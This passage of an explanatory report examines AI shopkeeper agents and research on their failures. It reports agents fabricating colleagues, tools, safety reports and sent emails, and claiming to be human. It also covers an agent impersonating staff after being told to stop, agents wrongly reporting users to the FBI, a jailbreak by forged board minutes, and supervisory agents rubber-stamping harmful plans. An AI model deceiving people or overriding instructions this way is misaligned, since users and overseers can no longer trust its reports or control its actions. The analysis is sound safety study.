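Models also fail in the opposite direction. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) tests agents when their company's interests conflict with the law, and describes agents that explicitly cover up fraud and violent crime. So reports of minor disputes don't show that models are generally too eager to call the police. The same model might report a harmless fee in one setting and hide a serious crime in another, depending on its instructions and whose side it thinks it is on.

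The paper also criticises an earlier study by Schoen and colleagues (2025), from the safety company Apollo Research and OpenAI. Two of that study's tests check whether an agent will report evidence of illegal activity to the authorities without telling its user. One test involves authorities in China and the other authorities in the United States. The study never specifies what the agent should do, so a developer can't tell whether a lower rate of reporting is an improvement.

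*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) instead asks models directly about reporting crimes. Each scenario varies the severity of the crime and how close the witness is to the offender, and the model has to answer yes or no with a short reason. The study separates the model's judgment of what is morally right from its prediction of what people would do and its own decision. This separation is useful because a model might answer that reporting a friend is right and that most people wouldn't do it, and its own decision could still go either way.

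All these tests start with wrongdoing that is real within the scenario and measure how a model responds. In the vending machine cases, the error came earlier, because Sonnet held the ordinary view that theft should be reported, but no theft had occurred. To measure this kind of error, researchers would need to give agents scenarios that look suspicious but have an innocent explanation, such as a late delivery or a fee the agent had forgotten, and count how often the agents accuse someone.

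### Whether agents should contact authorities unasked

The case for letting agents report wrongdoing to the authorities starts with the good that human whistleblowers do. The whistleblower programme of the SEC, which regulates American financial markets, recovered more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023, according to *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*. In the cases the paper examined, whistleblowing often harmed people's career prospects, and many had to overcome a fear of retaliation. An agent has no career to lose, and it may read thousands of invoices that no person would ever look at. If it saw evidence of poisoned food, saying nothing would hardly be safe.

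*Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) argues that if using AI for auditing is reasonable, so is using it for whistleblowing. But the role it proposes for AI is closer to auditing, partly because it considers current machines unable to recognise that their actions might be illegal. The tests of Opus 4 suggest otherwise, since the model recognised wrongdoing by its users. The harder problem is how often an agent sees wrongdoing where there is none.

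Agents that judge almost every dispute correctly could still send the police mostly false reports. Suppose, for illustration, that agents handle a million business disputes, ten of which involve a real crime. If they reported all ten crimes but also wrongly reported one in every 10,000 innocent disputes, the police would receive about 100 false reports and ten true ones.

The risks that discourage human whistleblowers also discourage frivolous reports. Few people would risk their job over $2, whereas Sonnet needed to send only one email to report to the FBI. At least 87% of the human whistleblowers in the 30 cases acted for apparently moral reasons, but good intentions wouldn't have prevented Sonnet's report, which was presumably sincere.

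*Whistleblowing and the machine* raises the legal questions of whether EU whistleblower protections cover people who delegate reporting to an AI, and who is liable when an agent wrongly shares information outside the proper channels. While these questions remain open, a shop owner could be responsible for an accusation they never saw.

An agent that suspects wrongdoing can, without contacting the authorities, refuse to take part, keep the records, and draft a report for a person to check and send. However, that person may be the one committing the crime. For agents with access to serious evidence, such as those that handle a hospital's records or a company's accounts, the owner could arrange in advance for an outside auditor to receive their warnings. The auditor would then compare the evidence with the facts before the police heard about it.

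The balance is clearer for an agent that runs a shop, because its disputes are mostly about late deliveries and small sums, and nearly all of them can wait for a person to review them. Emergencies, such as a fire or an injured customer, can't wait, but the owner can give the agent permission in advance to report them. A software block on emails to police and regulators would have stopped Sonnet's report if its email had been real, but it wouldn't have stopped Haiku 4.5, which used a form on a public website.

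## Losing track of who it is and inventing colleagues and tools

One afternoon in the spring of 2025, Claudius, the AI shopkeeper at Anthropic's office, invented a colleague. By the next day, it was also promising customers that it would deliver their orders in person. When they replied that it had no body, it responded with alarm about its own identity and tried to contact the company's security staff.

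### From Sarah to April Fool's Day

On the afternoon of 31 March, according to Anthropic, Claudius made up a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee named Sarah. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius became annoyed and threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services". It could hardly have carried out the threat, because its email tool reached only Andon Labs.

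During the exchanges, which went on overnight, Claudius claimed to have gone in person to 742 Evergreen Terrace, the address of the cartoon family the Simpsons, to sign its first contract with Andon Labs. It then seemed to slip into playing a real human.

On the morning of 1 April, Claudius told customers that it would deliver their products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes or carry anything. Claudius became alarmed by the confusion over its identity and tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff.

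Some press accounts say Claudius contacted real security guards. Anthropic writes only that Claudius tried to email them. Its email tool could not send real emails, so the guards could not have learned about the blazer that way.

Claudius then noticed that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes described a meeting with Anthropic security, where it supposedly learned that someone had modified it to believe it was a person as an April Fool's joke. Neither the meeting nor the joke had happened. Claudius gave the baffled employees this false explanation, stopped claiming to be human and went back to running the shop.

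Claudius's inventions seem to have built on each other. When a real employee denied that Sarah existed, Claudius could have concluded that it was wrong, but it decided that Andon Labs was unreliable instead. A memory of signing the contract in person would have strengthened its case. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reasoned in much the same way in Vending-Bench when it took a fee as proof of theft rather than as proof that its business was still open.

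The recovery is odder, because it depended on another false belief. According to the April Fool's story, someone had made Claudius believe it was a person, so Claudius could accept that it was an AI without taking back anything it had said the day before. Sonnet never found a similar story to explain its closed business. Claudius was also lucky that the episode happened around April Fool's Day, and it's unclear how it would have ended at another time of year.

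Anthropic says that it doesn't know what triggered the confusion or how Claudius recovered. It does name one suspicious feature of the setup. Claudius had been told that it was using email but discovered that it was using Slack. An agent that finds one false statement in its instructions has some reason to doubt the rest, including the line that called it "a digital agent". But Anthropic doesn't say whether Claudius made the discovery before it invented Sarah, and the discovery gave it little reason to conclude that it owned a blazer.

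Anthropic's larger worry is that many agents built on similar models could go wrong for similar reasons at the same time. It doesn't predict from one example that the economy will be full of such crises.

### A shopping script, a pricing team and a lease

Most things that shop agents invent are smaller and come up in ordinary conversation. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) describes an agent running on GPT-5 that pretended to have a tool for filling an Amazon shopping cart, which a human would then approve. When Axel Backlund of Andon Labs asked how the tool worked, the agent described a script that logged in with saved credentials, added the product and stopped at the final "Place Your Order" button.

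Backlund said he didn't think the tool existed and asked whether the agent was lying. It answered that the script ran on a separate server, which was why he couldn't find it in the list of tools. When he asked for the name and inputs, it gave the name amz_cart_stager, five inputs, and a checkout link that expired after 15 minutes. Finally he threatened to replace the model or shut the system down, and asked if the agent was absolutely sure. It still didn't admit that there was no script, but offered to stop preparing carts "to avoid confusion" and moved on to an order for an Apple Watch.

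An agent running on gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, invented colleagues. When Lukas Petersson asked who on its team made sure that prices were fair, it described a pricing and finance team with four roles, at least two of which had to review every price change. When he asked for names, the model wrote in its reasoning that it had no actual names and shouldn't fabricate real ones, then decided to use placeholders. It told him that the pricing lead was Alex Martinez and the compliance officer was Maria Chen, without saying that the names were placeholders.

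Petersson also asked the same model for the latest safety inspection report on a vending machine, but no report existed. The model considered asking him where the file was, then made up a link and a summary which said that the wiring was sound and there were no fire hazards. It also said that it had emailed him the PDF, after reasoning, "But we cannot send email. But we can say we did." This is more serious than making up a pricing team, which is mostly embarrassing, because someone could rely on the false safety report.

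NBC News reported in April 2026 that Luna, the agent at Andon Market in San Francisco, had falsely said it had ordered tea and signed the shop's lease. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, lists signing leases and ordering products among the actions Luna lied about. The entry's text is AI-generated, so its use of the word "lied" carries little weight.

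Luna described its position accurately at other times. In *On Running a Real Business*, a blog post from the shop's thirteenth day, Luna lists a body among the things it doesn't have and writes that Andon Labs "gave me a real lease".

PYMNTS reports that Mona, the agent at the Stockholm café, wrote to the city's alcohol licensing department in the name of an Andon Labs employee, reasoning that officials would respond faster to a human name. After someone told it to stop, it did this again under a different colleague's name.

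### Confusion, eagerness to please and convenience

All of these statements were false, but the agents seem to have made them for different reasons. An agent may be confused and believe what it has made up. It may invent something it was asked for because that seems more helpful than giving no answer. Or it may know the truth and lie because the lie seems useful for its task.

Claudius is the clearest case of confusion. As far as the published account shows, nobody prompted it to invent Sarah. It quarreled with its only supplier over her, which makes sense only if it thought she was real, and the meeting with security appeared in its notes before it told the employees about it. An agent that merely wanted to please its customers would have had no reason to write to security. This evidence isn't conclusive, since a model playing a part could do all of these things, but there is much more of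 it than for the other cases.

The visible reasoning of gpt-oss-20b shows that it knew it had no names, no report and no way of sending email, and each invention directly answered a request from Petersson. Andon Labs thinks practically all the deception it has found is of this type, in which an agent fabricates something to please a customer. It distinguishes this from the more common false statements about orders, which occur when the right information has dropped out of the context window or the agent didn't check. The agent usually apologises and corrects those statements when challenged.

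GPT-5's agent didn't, and Andon Labs puts its cart tool in the same class as the pricing team. A wish to please the questioner explains the start of that conversation better than the end, because by his third message Backlund plainly wanted a confession. The agent may by then have been keeping its story consistent, since each new answer had to fit the earlier ones. It may also have believed the script existed, because models sometimes have false beliefs about their own tools. The published excerpt includes none of the agent's private reasoning, so we can't rule this out.

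Asking the agent to use the tool would have been more informative than asking about it. An agent can easily keep describing a nonexistent tool for as long as it is questioned, but trying to call one returns an error. An agent that was honestly mistaken would probably make the call and be surprised, while one that knew the tool didn't exist would have to find an excuse.

Mona used a colleague's name in its emails for convenience. The reason it gave makes sense only if it knew that it was not that person. It is harder to explain why Mona did it again after being told to stop. The instruction may have dropped out of its context window, or Mona may have thought that it applied only to that colleague's name. In either case, Mona kept track of its task throughout, so this was misconduct rather than derailment.

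It wasn't harmless, though, because a licensing office needs to know who is making statements to it, and two employees had their names on letters they hadn't written. Software that sets the sender's name and signature on every email would make it harder for an agent to write as someone else, but it wouldn't have helped Claudius, which used its own name throughout.

Luna's claims are the hardest to explain. If its purchase records showed that it had tried to order the tea and failed, it could simply have lost track of the order. If it had never tried, it would matter whether someone had just asked about tea. The claim about the lease can't be a confused memory of an order, but it resembles one of Claudius's claims. Both agents said they had signed a contract, as a shop owner would have done.

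### Why a shopkeeper might turn into a person

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post on Anthropic's alignment research blog, gives the leading explanation for that resemblance. A language model first learns to predict text, most of it written by and about people. To predict what a character in a story will say next, it must track what that character knows and wants, so it learns to simulate a huge range of characters. Later training selects and refines one of them, a helpful AI called the Assistant. When someone writes to a chatbot, the model produces what the Assistant would answer.

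The Assistant is built largely from human material, and the model sometimes talks as if it were human. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". OpenAI's o3 has claimed that it ran code on its own MacBook Pro and miscopied a number from the screen. Marks and colleagues count the blazer claim as a more extreme example, in which the model simulates the Assistant as if it were literally a human being.

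A business role plausibly makes this more likely. In the text that models learn from, nearly everyone who owns a vending machine is a person. Claudius's instructions called it the owner and gave it a name, an email address and the location of its "home office". Only one line called it a digital agent, and that line was mainly about how to get humans to do the physical work. Marks and colleagues compare a model with contradictory beliefs about its character to an actor who has received inconsistent stage directions. They are discussing mistakes in arithmetic, but the comparison also fits Claudius's instructions.

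The explanation also accounts for the odd details. A shop owner who signs a contract does so at some address, and a model with no real address to give may well produce one that appears in many texts.

In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, Diep (2025) gave sixteen open models either neutral instructions or one of four professional roles, and asked each model four questions about its knowledge and expertise. The models acknowledged being an AI in at least 99.8% of their answers under neutral instructions, but in 36.2% when given a professional role.

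Diep also tried adding a sentence that told models to answer honestly if someone asked about their true nature. This raised the rate from 22.7% to 66.6%, while a general instruction to be honest raised it only to 26.2%. So the models hadn't forgotten what they were, and many had apparently treated the role as a reason not to mention it. That fits Luna, which openly said it had no body in a post about being an AI shopkeeper. It fits Claudius less well, because promising to turn up in a tie goes much further than leaving out that you are an AI, and Claudius's customers told it directly that it was a language model.

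A more serious weakness is that the explanation doesn't account for the timing. Claudius had the same instructions all along, yet the confusion came on 31 March and was gone within about a day. The explanation also fits almost any outcome, since whether an agent calls itself an AI or a man, it can be described as playing a character, either the Assistant or a human. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the explanation is. A proper test would run the same shop many times under different instructions, with "owner" replaced by something like "software that manages a vending machine", and count how often the agent claimed to have a body.

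### Measurements of persona drift

Other researchers have tried to observe a model leaving its usual character. For *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues had three open models answer the same 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded the models' internal activity. They subtracted the average activity across the roles from the activity of the model answering as itself. The difference is a direction inside the model, much like the emotion vectors in Claude. The further a reply lies along it, the more the model is behaving as the Assistant, its usual character.

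When Lu and colleagues told Qwen 3 32B that it was a debugger and asked for its name, it normally answered that it was Qwen, a large language model. After they pushed it the other way, away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years of experience. In the role of an economist, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Gemma 2 27B, by contrast, rarely claimed to be human and more often took on nonhuman identities. A harder push made the models' writing theatrical or mystical.

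These invented lives are the closest laboratory parallel to Claudius's talk of wearing a blazer, but Lu and colleagues produced them by tampering with the models, and nobody did that to Claudius. They also studied drift that happens by itself, in conversations of up to 15 turns in which another model played the user. The models stayed close to the Assistant persona when the conversation was about coding or writing, but moved steadily away from it when the conversation resembled therapy or the user pressed them about their own nature.

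On this evidence, running a shop should be fairly safe for an agent, since stock lists and prices are closer to coding than to therapy. The argument over Sarah was different because a dispute about whom Claudius had spoken to, and how its contract had begun, would have called for details of its background. In one of the test conversations, Qwen played an information broker who dealt in insider tips, and questions about its background moved it further from the Assistant. Practical requests for explanations gradually brought it back, until it began to refuse some harmful questions. The employees who later pointed out that Claudius couldn't wear clothes were also asking it to think about its own nature, which may have made things worse.

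Another of the findings counts against this reading. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message rather than on its previous position. If so, a few ordinary requests for snacks should have quickly led Claudius to identify as an AI again. Instead, it offered to deliver ordinary orders in person.

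Lu and colleagues also found a way to hold a model in place, which they call activation capping. At certain layers of the network, they replace the internal state h with

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where v is the Assistant direction, ⟨h, v⟩ is how far the state lies along it, and τ is the lowest value they allow. Suppose that v has length 1 and τ is 5. A state at 6 stays as it is, because the minimum is then zero. For a state at 2, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds three units of v and brings the state back up to 5. With the best settings, this cut harmful replies to prompts that assign the model a harmful role by nearly 60%, with no loss on four tests of ability. The method needs access to a model's insides, which the companies that make the models have and most shop owners don't.

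Fifteen turns is much shorter than a month in a shop, and the three models were well behind the best of their time. *ContextEcho* (2026) comes closer to the length of a real job. It measured drift in 23 leading models from ten organisations over a programming session of 9,643 steps. Some drifted almost immediately and others after tens of steps, while one hardly changed. So coding doesn't reliably keep a model in character over a long session. The drift also didn't reliably reset after compaction, in which the harness replaces old history with a summary to save space.

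The drift in *ContextEcho* mostly affected the models' tone and how they presented themselves, and barely changed their answers to plain factual questions. That resembles the radio stations' changes of style more than an agent inventing a supplier's employee. Persona drift could help explain the agent's claim about the blazer, but it doesn't explain why the agent had earlier invented Sarah.

An agent can also lose its identity through a simpler technical fault. Several harnesses have lost the system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of the model's text, when resuming an interrupted session. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) uses this fault as a natural experiment and finds that a model can still have an assigned character represented in the conversation without speaking as that character. Claudius had nearly the opposite problem. It kept speaking as the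 shopkeeper but lost the line that said the shopkeeper was software. Customers reminded it every day that it ran a shop, but they would have had little reason to mention that it was a program until it promised to visit in person, wearing a blazer.

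## When an AI manager supervises an AI worker

Claudius lost money in the first phase of Project Vend, partly by being too generous. For the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the company gave it a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash with the title of chief executive. A third agent, Clothius, designed and ordered custom merchandise. Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and Seymour ran on the same underlying model.

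The business consisted mainly of small office fridges. Seymour had a tool for setting goals, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss. Claudius had to report back in a shared Slack channel and get Seymour's approval for financial decisions. In one message, Seymour praised a day's revenue of $408.75, banned prices with a margin under 50%, and urged Claudius to "build the empire".

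The same message set a quarterly revenue target of $15,000, put revenue so far at $2,649.20, and gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25, when it should have been $12,350.80. The error did no harm, but Seymour's main job was to watch the numbers.

### Fewer discounts, more refunds

After Seymour arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away fell by half. Those were the faults Anthropic had most wanted to fix. Seymour also turned down more than 100 requests from Claudius to treat a customer leniently, but it approved about eight times as many.

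Meanwhile, refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic notes that both gave up the revenue entirely, whereas a discount gives up only part. It concludes that the shop may have started making money despite its chief executive.

A shop can meet its targets this way and still lose money. Suppose an item costs the shop $12 and sells for $20. With a 25% discount, the shop sells it for $15 and makes $3. If Claudius refuses the discount, sells at full price and later refunds the customer, who keeps the item, the shop loses $12. A target based on discounts or loss-making sales would not count that loss, because the item originally sold at full price and for a profit.

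Store credit can be even more expensive. Andon Labs describes an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 that offered $50 of credit for $1 during a "Happy Hour". A customer asked for a thousand of these, and the agent sold him $50,000 of credit for $1,000. It then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit he was buying.

Customers kept asking Claudius and Seymour for favours, both agents were inclined to grant them, and refunds and credits were still available. There is no sign that the agents switched to refunds to get around the rules. A target for the total dollar value of all concessions would have been harder to meet by accident.

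It is somewhat unclear how much harm the extra refunds did, because Anthropic reports changes in the number of refunds, not the amounts of money involved. The shop was also growing, with new machines in San Francisco, New York and London, and more orders would normally lead to more refunds, some of them deserved. Growth can't explain why discounts fell, but Seymour may not have been the only cause. In the same phase, Claudius got a better model and better instructions, and Anthropic's staff were getting tired of haggling.

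### An illegal onion contract and a disputed election

A product engineer asked Claudius for a contract to buy a lot of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Neither agent objected, and Seymour called the idea brilliant and drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. The engineer would buy the onions elsewhere in January. If they cost more than $0.65 a pound, the shop would pay the engineer the difference, and if they cost less, the engineer would pay the shop.

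If onions cost $1 a pound in January, the shop would have owed $140, and at $0.50 it would have received $60. The shop would have sold no onions and earned no margin, so Seymour had turned a bulk order into a bet on their price. Seymour had apparently forgotten its own rule about 50% margins, or didn't think it applied.

The contract was also illegal. Another employee, who happened to be reading the channel, told the agents about the Onion Futures Act of 1958, which bans exactly this kind of deal in the United States, and Seymour cancelled the contract. The law is obscure but a favourite of trivia lovers, so the model may well have known about it and not thought to check. The second agent's review of the deal didn't catch the problem.

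Claudius had also been confused about who its boss was. When Anthropic's staff voted on a name for the new chief executive, an employee called Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague claimed their whole part of the organisation had voted for it, and Claudius believed this without evidence. The colleague then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", and Claudius announced that Mihir himself had been elected chief executive. The people running the project had to step in and give the job to Seymour.

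This mistake was easy to correct because the office was full of people who knew about the project. But a manager can't control a worker that doesn't know who its manager is, and Claudius had accepted a new manager based on an unverified vote.

### The coup at the Wall Street Journal

In mid-November 2025, Anthropic let journalists test both the old and the new setup. The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025), by Joanna Stern, describes what happened over the next three weeks.

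In the first version, Claudius ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and worked alone. It refused to order a PlayStation 5 while only a handful of people were talking to it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the channel. Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, spent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a two-hour giveaway. Another journalist invented a company rule and told it to stop charging for goods, so it cut every price to zero. It also bought the PlayStation. The business had started with $1,000 and was soon more than $1,000 in the red.

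After a week, Anthropic switched to the second version, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash. Seymour ended the free promotion, and for a while Claudius refused price cuts and special requests. The model and the management changed at the same time, so it's unclear which caused the improvement.

Long came back with a forged document stating that the business was a public-benefit corporation whose mission included fun. She added minutes of a board meeting that had never taken place. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Seymour's power to approve decisions and stopped all for-profit sales.

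Claudius spotted the forgery and told Seymour that the minutes appeared to be fabricated, calling them "a fraud attempt to usurp your authority as CEO". Seymour told it to demand confirmation from one of four named colleagues and to accept no orders until then. But after more discussion with Claudius, Seymour accepted the board's decision, and everything was free again.

Seymour and Claudius began with the right answer and talked themselves out of it. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius's context window had filled up, making it easier to lose track of goals and rules. That may partly explain this, but Seymour had its own instructions and had just stated the right rule. The model also had fewer safeguards than the public versions of Claude.

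Seymour's proposed check, confirmation from an "actual board member", was also weak because it depended on the business having a board. The only evidence of one in the published account is Long's forged paperwork. Anthropic and Andon Labs had installed Seymour and could have settled the matter at once, but neither agent asks them in the published exchange.

### Why Seymour was a weak supervisor

Anthropic thinks that Seymour shared many of Claudius's blind spots because the two ran on the same model. Suppose Claudius agrees to ten bad deals and its manager overlooks one bad deal in five. About two of the ten would get through if the manager's mistakes were unrelated to Claudius's, but if the manager overlooked the same things as Claudius, all ten would get through despite the review.

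The manager also got much of its information from the worker. Seymour could follow the revenue, but to judge whether a customer deserved a refund, it relied on Claudius's account of what had been said and delivered. If Claudius had believed a customer's story, its request for approval would probably have repeated the story as fact.

Both agents also tried to please others, a tendency that Andon Labs found in all its shop agents. Seymour was instructed to be a strict chief executive, which was supposed to counteract this, but the same training had made both it and Claudius agreeable. They were so agreeable with each other that they sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence".

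In one Andon Labs deployment, a chief executive agent supervised two other agents for months, and neither ever tried to overrule or bypass it. Disobedience doesn't seem to have been the problem. If workers follow orders that reliably, the quality of the orders matters a great deal.

### Dividing the work

Clothius was a more successful addition. It had its own tools for putting images on products and ordering them, and many of its products made a decent profit. The most popular was an Anthropic-branded stress ball. Clothius even made money on some tungsten cubes, which Claudius had lost so much money on in the first phase. Andon Labs had helped by buying a laser to engrave them.

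Anthropic thinks Clothius did well partly because its role was clearly separate from Claudius's, which let Claudius concentrate on food and drink. Lukas Petersson drew a similar lesson from Vendo's muddled conference orders. He told Lichtenberg that the agent was "really good" when it had a single task. Clothius took over some of Claudius's work, while Seymour gave Claudius more messages to read and reports to write.

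The comparison is somewhat unfair to Seymour, because custom T-shirts for enthusiastic employees are easier to sell at a profit than cans of cola. Saying no to customers is also a thankless job, and these models' dispositions made them poorly suited to it.

Splitting up work creates a need for supervision, because someone has to check that each part was done. In Vending-Bench, the main agent had one tool for instructing its sub-agent and another for asking what it had done. Backlund and Petersson report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet used the second tool to find out what the sub-agent had achieved, for example after a restock. Other models generally handed out tasks and didn't follow up.

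Sonnet also earned the most, with an average final net worth of $2,217.93 compared with $906.86 for o3-mini, the next best model. Its questions may have helped, but it also sent more emails and kept to a steadier routine. In Sonnet's worst run, the sub-agent reported errors accurately, but the reports didn't prevent failure because Sonnet was already acting on a false belief.

### Experiments with teams of agents

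Project Vend had one manager, and its customers were trying to trick it. Controlled experiments can compare the same model with and without a team.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating only 27 of them would already bring the average cost to $1,445 per patient.

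In some runs, a single agent did the whole job. In others, a manager agent split the job into eight parts and gave each to a different worker running on the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models tested, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but about 1 for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1.

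Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of this gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, to notice that it was missing patients, and to fix the problem when they did notice. Adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the single agent's average advantage across the models from 24 points to about 4, so they account for 84% of it.

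That percentage is probably less reliable than it looks. Another model judged the agents' actions from the records, already knowing each run's final result. It had to support its judgments with quotations, but knowing that patients had been missed could still have influenced what it looked for. In a second task, building a news recommender, the same behaviours explained the gap much less clearly. Mythos Preview also had the smallest gap on that task, at 3 points, so a model's result in one kind of team doesn't predict its result in another.

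More supervision by the manager didn't consistently bring the sepsis teams back to the level of a single agent. Srinivasan and colleagues had the manager review every piece of work, then told it to look specifically for safety problems, and in another version made workers report any safety concern to it. The most reliable remedy was to make one of the eight workers responsible for the safety of the finished software, with permission to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone. That worker could both run and edit the software, which the manager could only run.

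An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), describes a useless review. An agent devised a way of recommending news that maximised misinformation and asked a second agent to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced method, but it approved the plan without mentioning the conflict between the two. Reviewers in these teams tended to run the existing tests and approve the work. In simulated consulting firms, agents ignored colleagues that raised ethical objections and then stopped emailing them.

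These teams were better than single agents at reaching their business goals but worse at following ethical guidelines. Seymour and Claudius seem to have had the opposite problem, since they were generous at the expense of profit. Both problems may arise because agents neglect whatever isn't part of their immediate task. A consultant agent working on a financial projection has no reason to think about ethics, and a shopkeeper agent dealing with an unhappy customer may not think about the quarterly target. But the ethical gap in the consulting tasks nearly disappeared when Shen and colleagues replaced Claude Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5, and they did not find similar gaps in the two GPT models they tested.

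*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of failures, sorting the problems in 1,642 records of agent teams into 14 types. Problems with the design of the system, such as unclear roles, made up 44.2%, breakdowns between agents 32.3%, and failures to check the work properly 23.5%. Adding a checker therefore wouldn't directly address most of the problems, although a good one might catch some of them before they did damage. Authority can help when roles are unclear. In one case, success rose by 9.4% when the researchers made sure that the chief executive agent had the final say.

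### When a manager helps

In *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?*, Liu (2026) tested AI managers on real programming problems, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the stronger model and GPT-5-mini as the weaker one. In the full version of the setup, the manager decided what the worker should investigate, wrote a plan based on the worker's reports, and reviewed the result. In the simpler version, the manager only reviewed finished work.

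| Manager | Worker | Manager's job | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Strong model | None | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| None | Weak model | None | 101 of 200 (51%) |
| Strong model | Weak model | Review only | 106 of 199 (53%) |
| Strong model | Weak model | Direct and review | 124 of 200 (62%) |
| None | Weak model | None | 22 of 50 (44%) |
| Weak model | Weak model | Direct and review | 21 of 50 (42%) |

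When a strong model managed a weak one, the pair did about as well as the strong model working alone, with about a fifth as many of the strong model's tokens. Most of the benefit came from directing the work, since review alone added only two percentage points.

Liu concludes that a weak manager makes a weak worker slightly worse, but the difference is one problem out of 50, which could easily be chance. The safer conclusion is that the weak manager didn't help, even though the pair used about five times as many tokens as the worker alone. Seymour was likewise no more capable than Claudius, the worker it managed.

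Liu's early tests suggest that direct access to everything Claudius could see might not have been enough to make Seymour a better manager. When the manager in those tests could read the code itself, it tended to glance at a file and announce that the problem was already fixed, and it solved at most one of five test problems. Without access, it solved two, or three when it could ask the worker for more information. Five problems are too few to prove much. A manager that relies on reports also can't plan for a detail that no report mentions. The worker solved one problem only because it added something missing from the manager's plan.

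*Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) compared AI teams that wrote reports on the same 43 laptops and differed only in whether the manager could send work back. Teams whose manager could do so used 51.5% more tokens, and a panel of AI judges rated their reports slightly less useful, at 4.62 out of 5 compared with 4.72.

The first drafts were equally good. When the manager demanded a revision, the writer usually kept most of the text and made it more cautious, so the final reports contained 53% more words such as "may" and "could". The difference in quality is small, and two human readers didn't clearly confirm it. They preferred the report from the team without this authority in 21 of 39 choices. But the extra cost and the writer's reaction to vague criticism are clear.

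Agachan and colleagues recommend that a manager send work back only when it can point to a failed check. Their experiment doesn't directly show that this works, because nearly every report already had the laptop's specifications right, so a check had almost no errors to catch. The advice is still sensible for a shop. Seymour could have compared a refund request with the delivery record, or a proposed price with what the item had cost. But it could not judge from Claudius's summary whether a customer was really disappointed.

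Replacing the manager may also matter less than replacing the worker. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker (2026)* put a manager running on one model in charge of four workers running on another, in a game where the workers could contribute tokens to the group. Qwen workers cooperated 91% to 95% of the time, whether their manager was Claude, Grok or GPT-4o. Claude and Grok workers always cooperated, even under a Qwen manager. Claude workers did give less under a Qwen manager, contributing only 10 tokens compared with about 20 under a Claude or Grok manager.

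In Liu's results, by contrast, a better manager clearly helped, but the tasks were different. Good directions can help a programmer that doesn't know where the bug is, while a worker in a cooperation game already knows what cooperating means. Claudius lacked information about suppliers and costs, which a well-informed manager could have supplied. It was also too willing to give things away, and a manager with the same inclination was unlikely to change that.

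## When AI agents amplify one another's messages

Seymour Cash, the AI manager of Anthropic's office shop, had the job of keeping Claudius to its targets. At night, when presumably few customers interrupted them, the two agents sometimes kept talking to each other until morning.

Anthropic published part of one of these conversations. Seymour announced "ETERNAL TRANSCENDENCE INFINITE COMPLETE" and reported that the business had gone from $0 to $527 in 12 hours and 47 minutes and had an infinite pipeline across four continents. Claudius called this "the absolute pinnacle of achievement", repeated the figures and added that 27 notes chronicled the journey.

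The $527 may well have been real, and it would have been a good day, since Seymour had once praised Claudius for taking $408.75. But Anthropic lists machines in only three cities, on two continents, and no business has infinite orders on the way. The only new information in Claudius's reply was the number of notes, which were apparently about the achievement. Both agents kept calling their messages final, but each one gave the other something more to answer.

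### The "nuclear" payment crisis

Andon Labs describes a much darker example of the same style. In one of its deployments, a manager agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 supervised two other agents. Customers were asking for refunds, which Andon Labs' staff handled by hand, but the staff didn't respond for some time.

At 7:09 p.m., the manager noted in its reasoning that task 442 was blocked and that it had been waiting for more than 30 minutes. A human manager might have told the customers that their refunds could take until the next day. The agent instead wrote of an "EMPIRE NUCLEAR PAYMENT APOCALYPSE CRISIS" and declared, over dozens of lines, that the payment system was annihilated and the empire's foundation destroyed. It wrote many similar passages during the episode, along with notes and tasks in the same language that had almost no practical meaning. A person had to make the refunds,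 so none of this text could speed them up.

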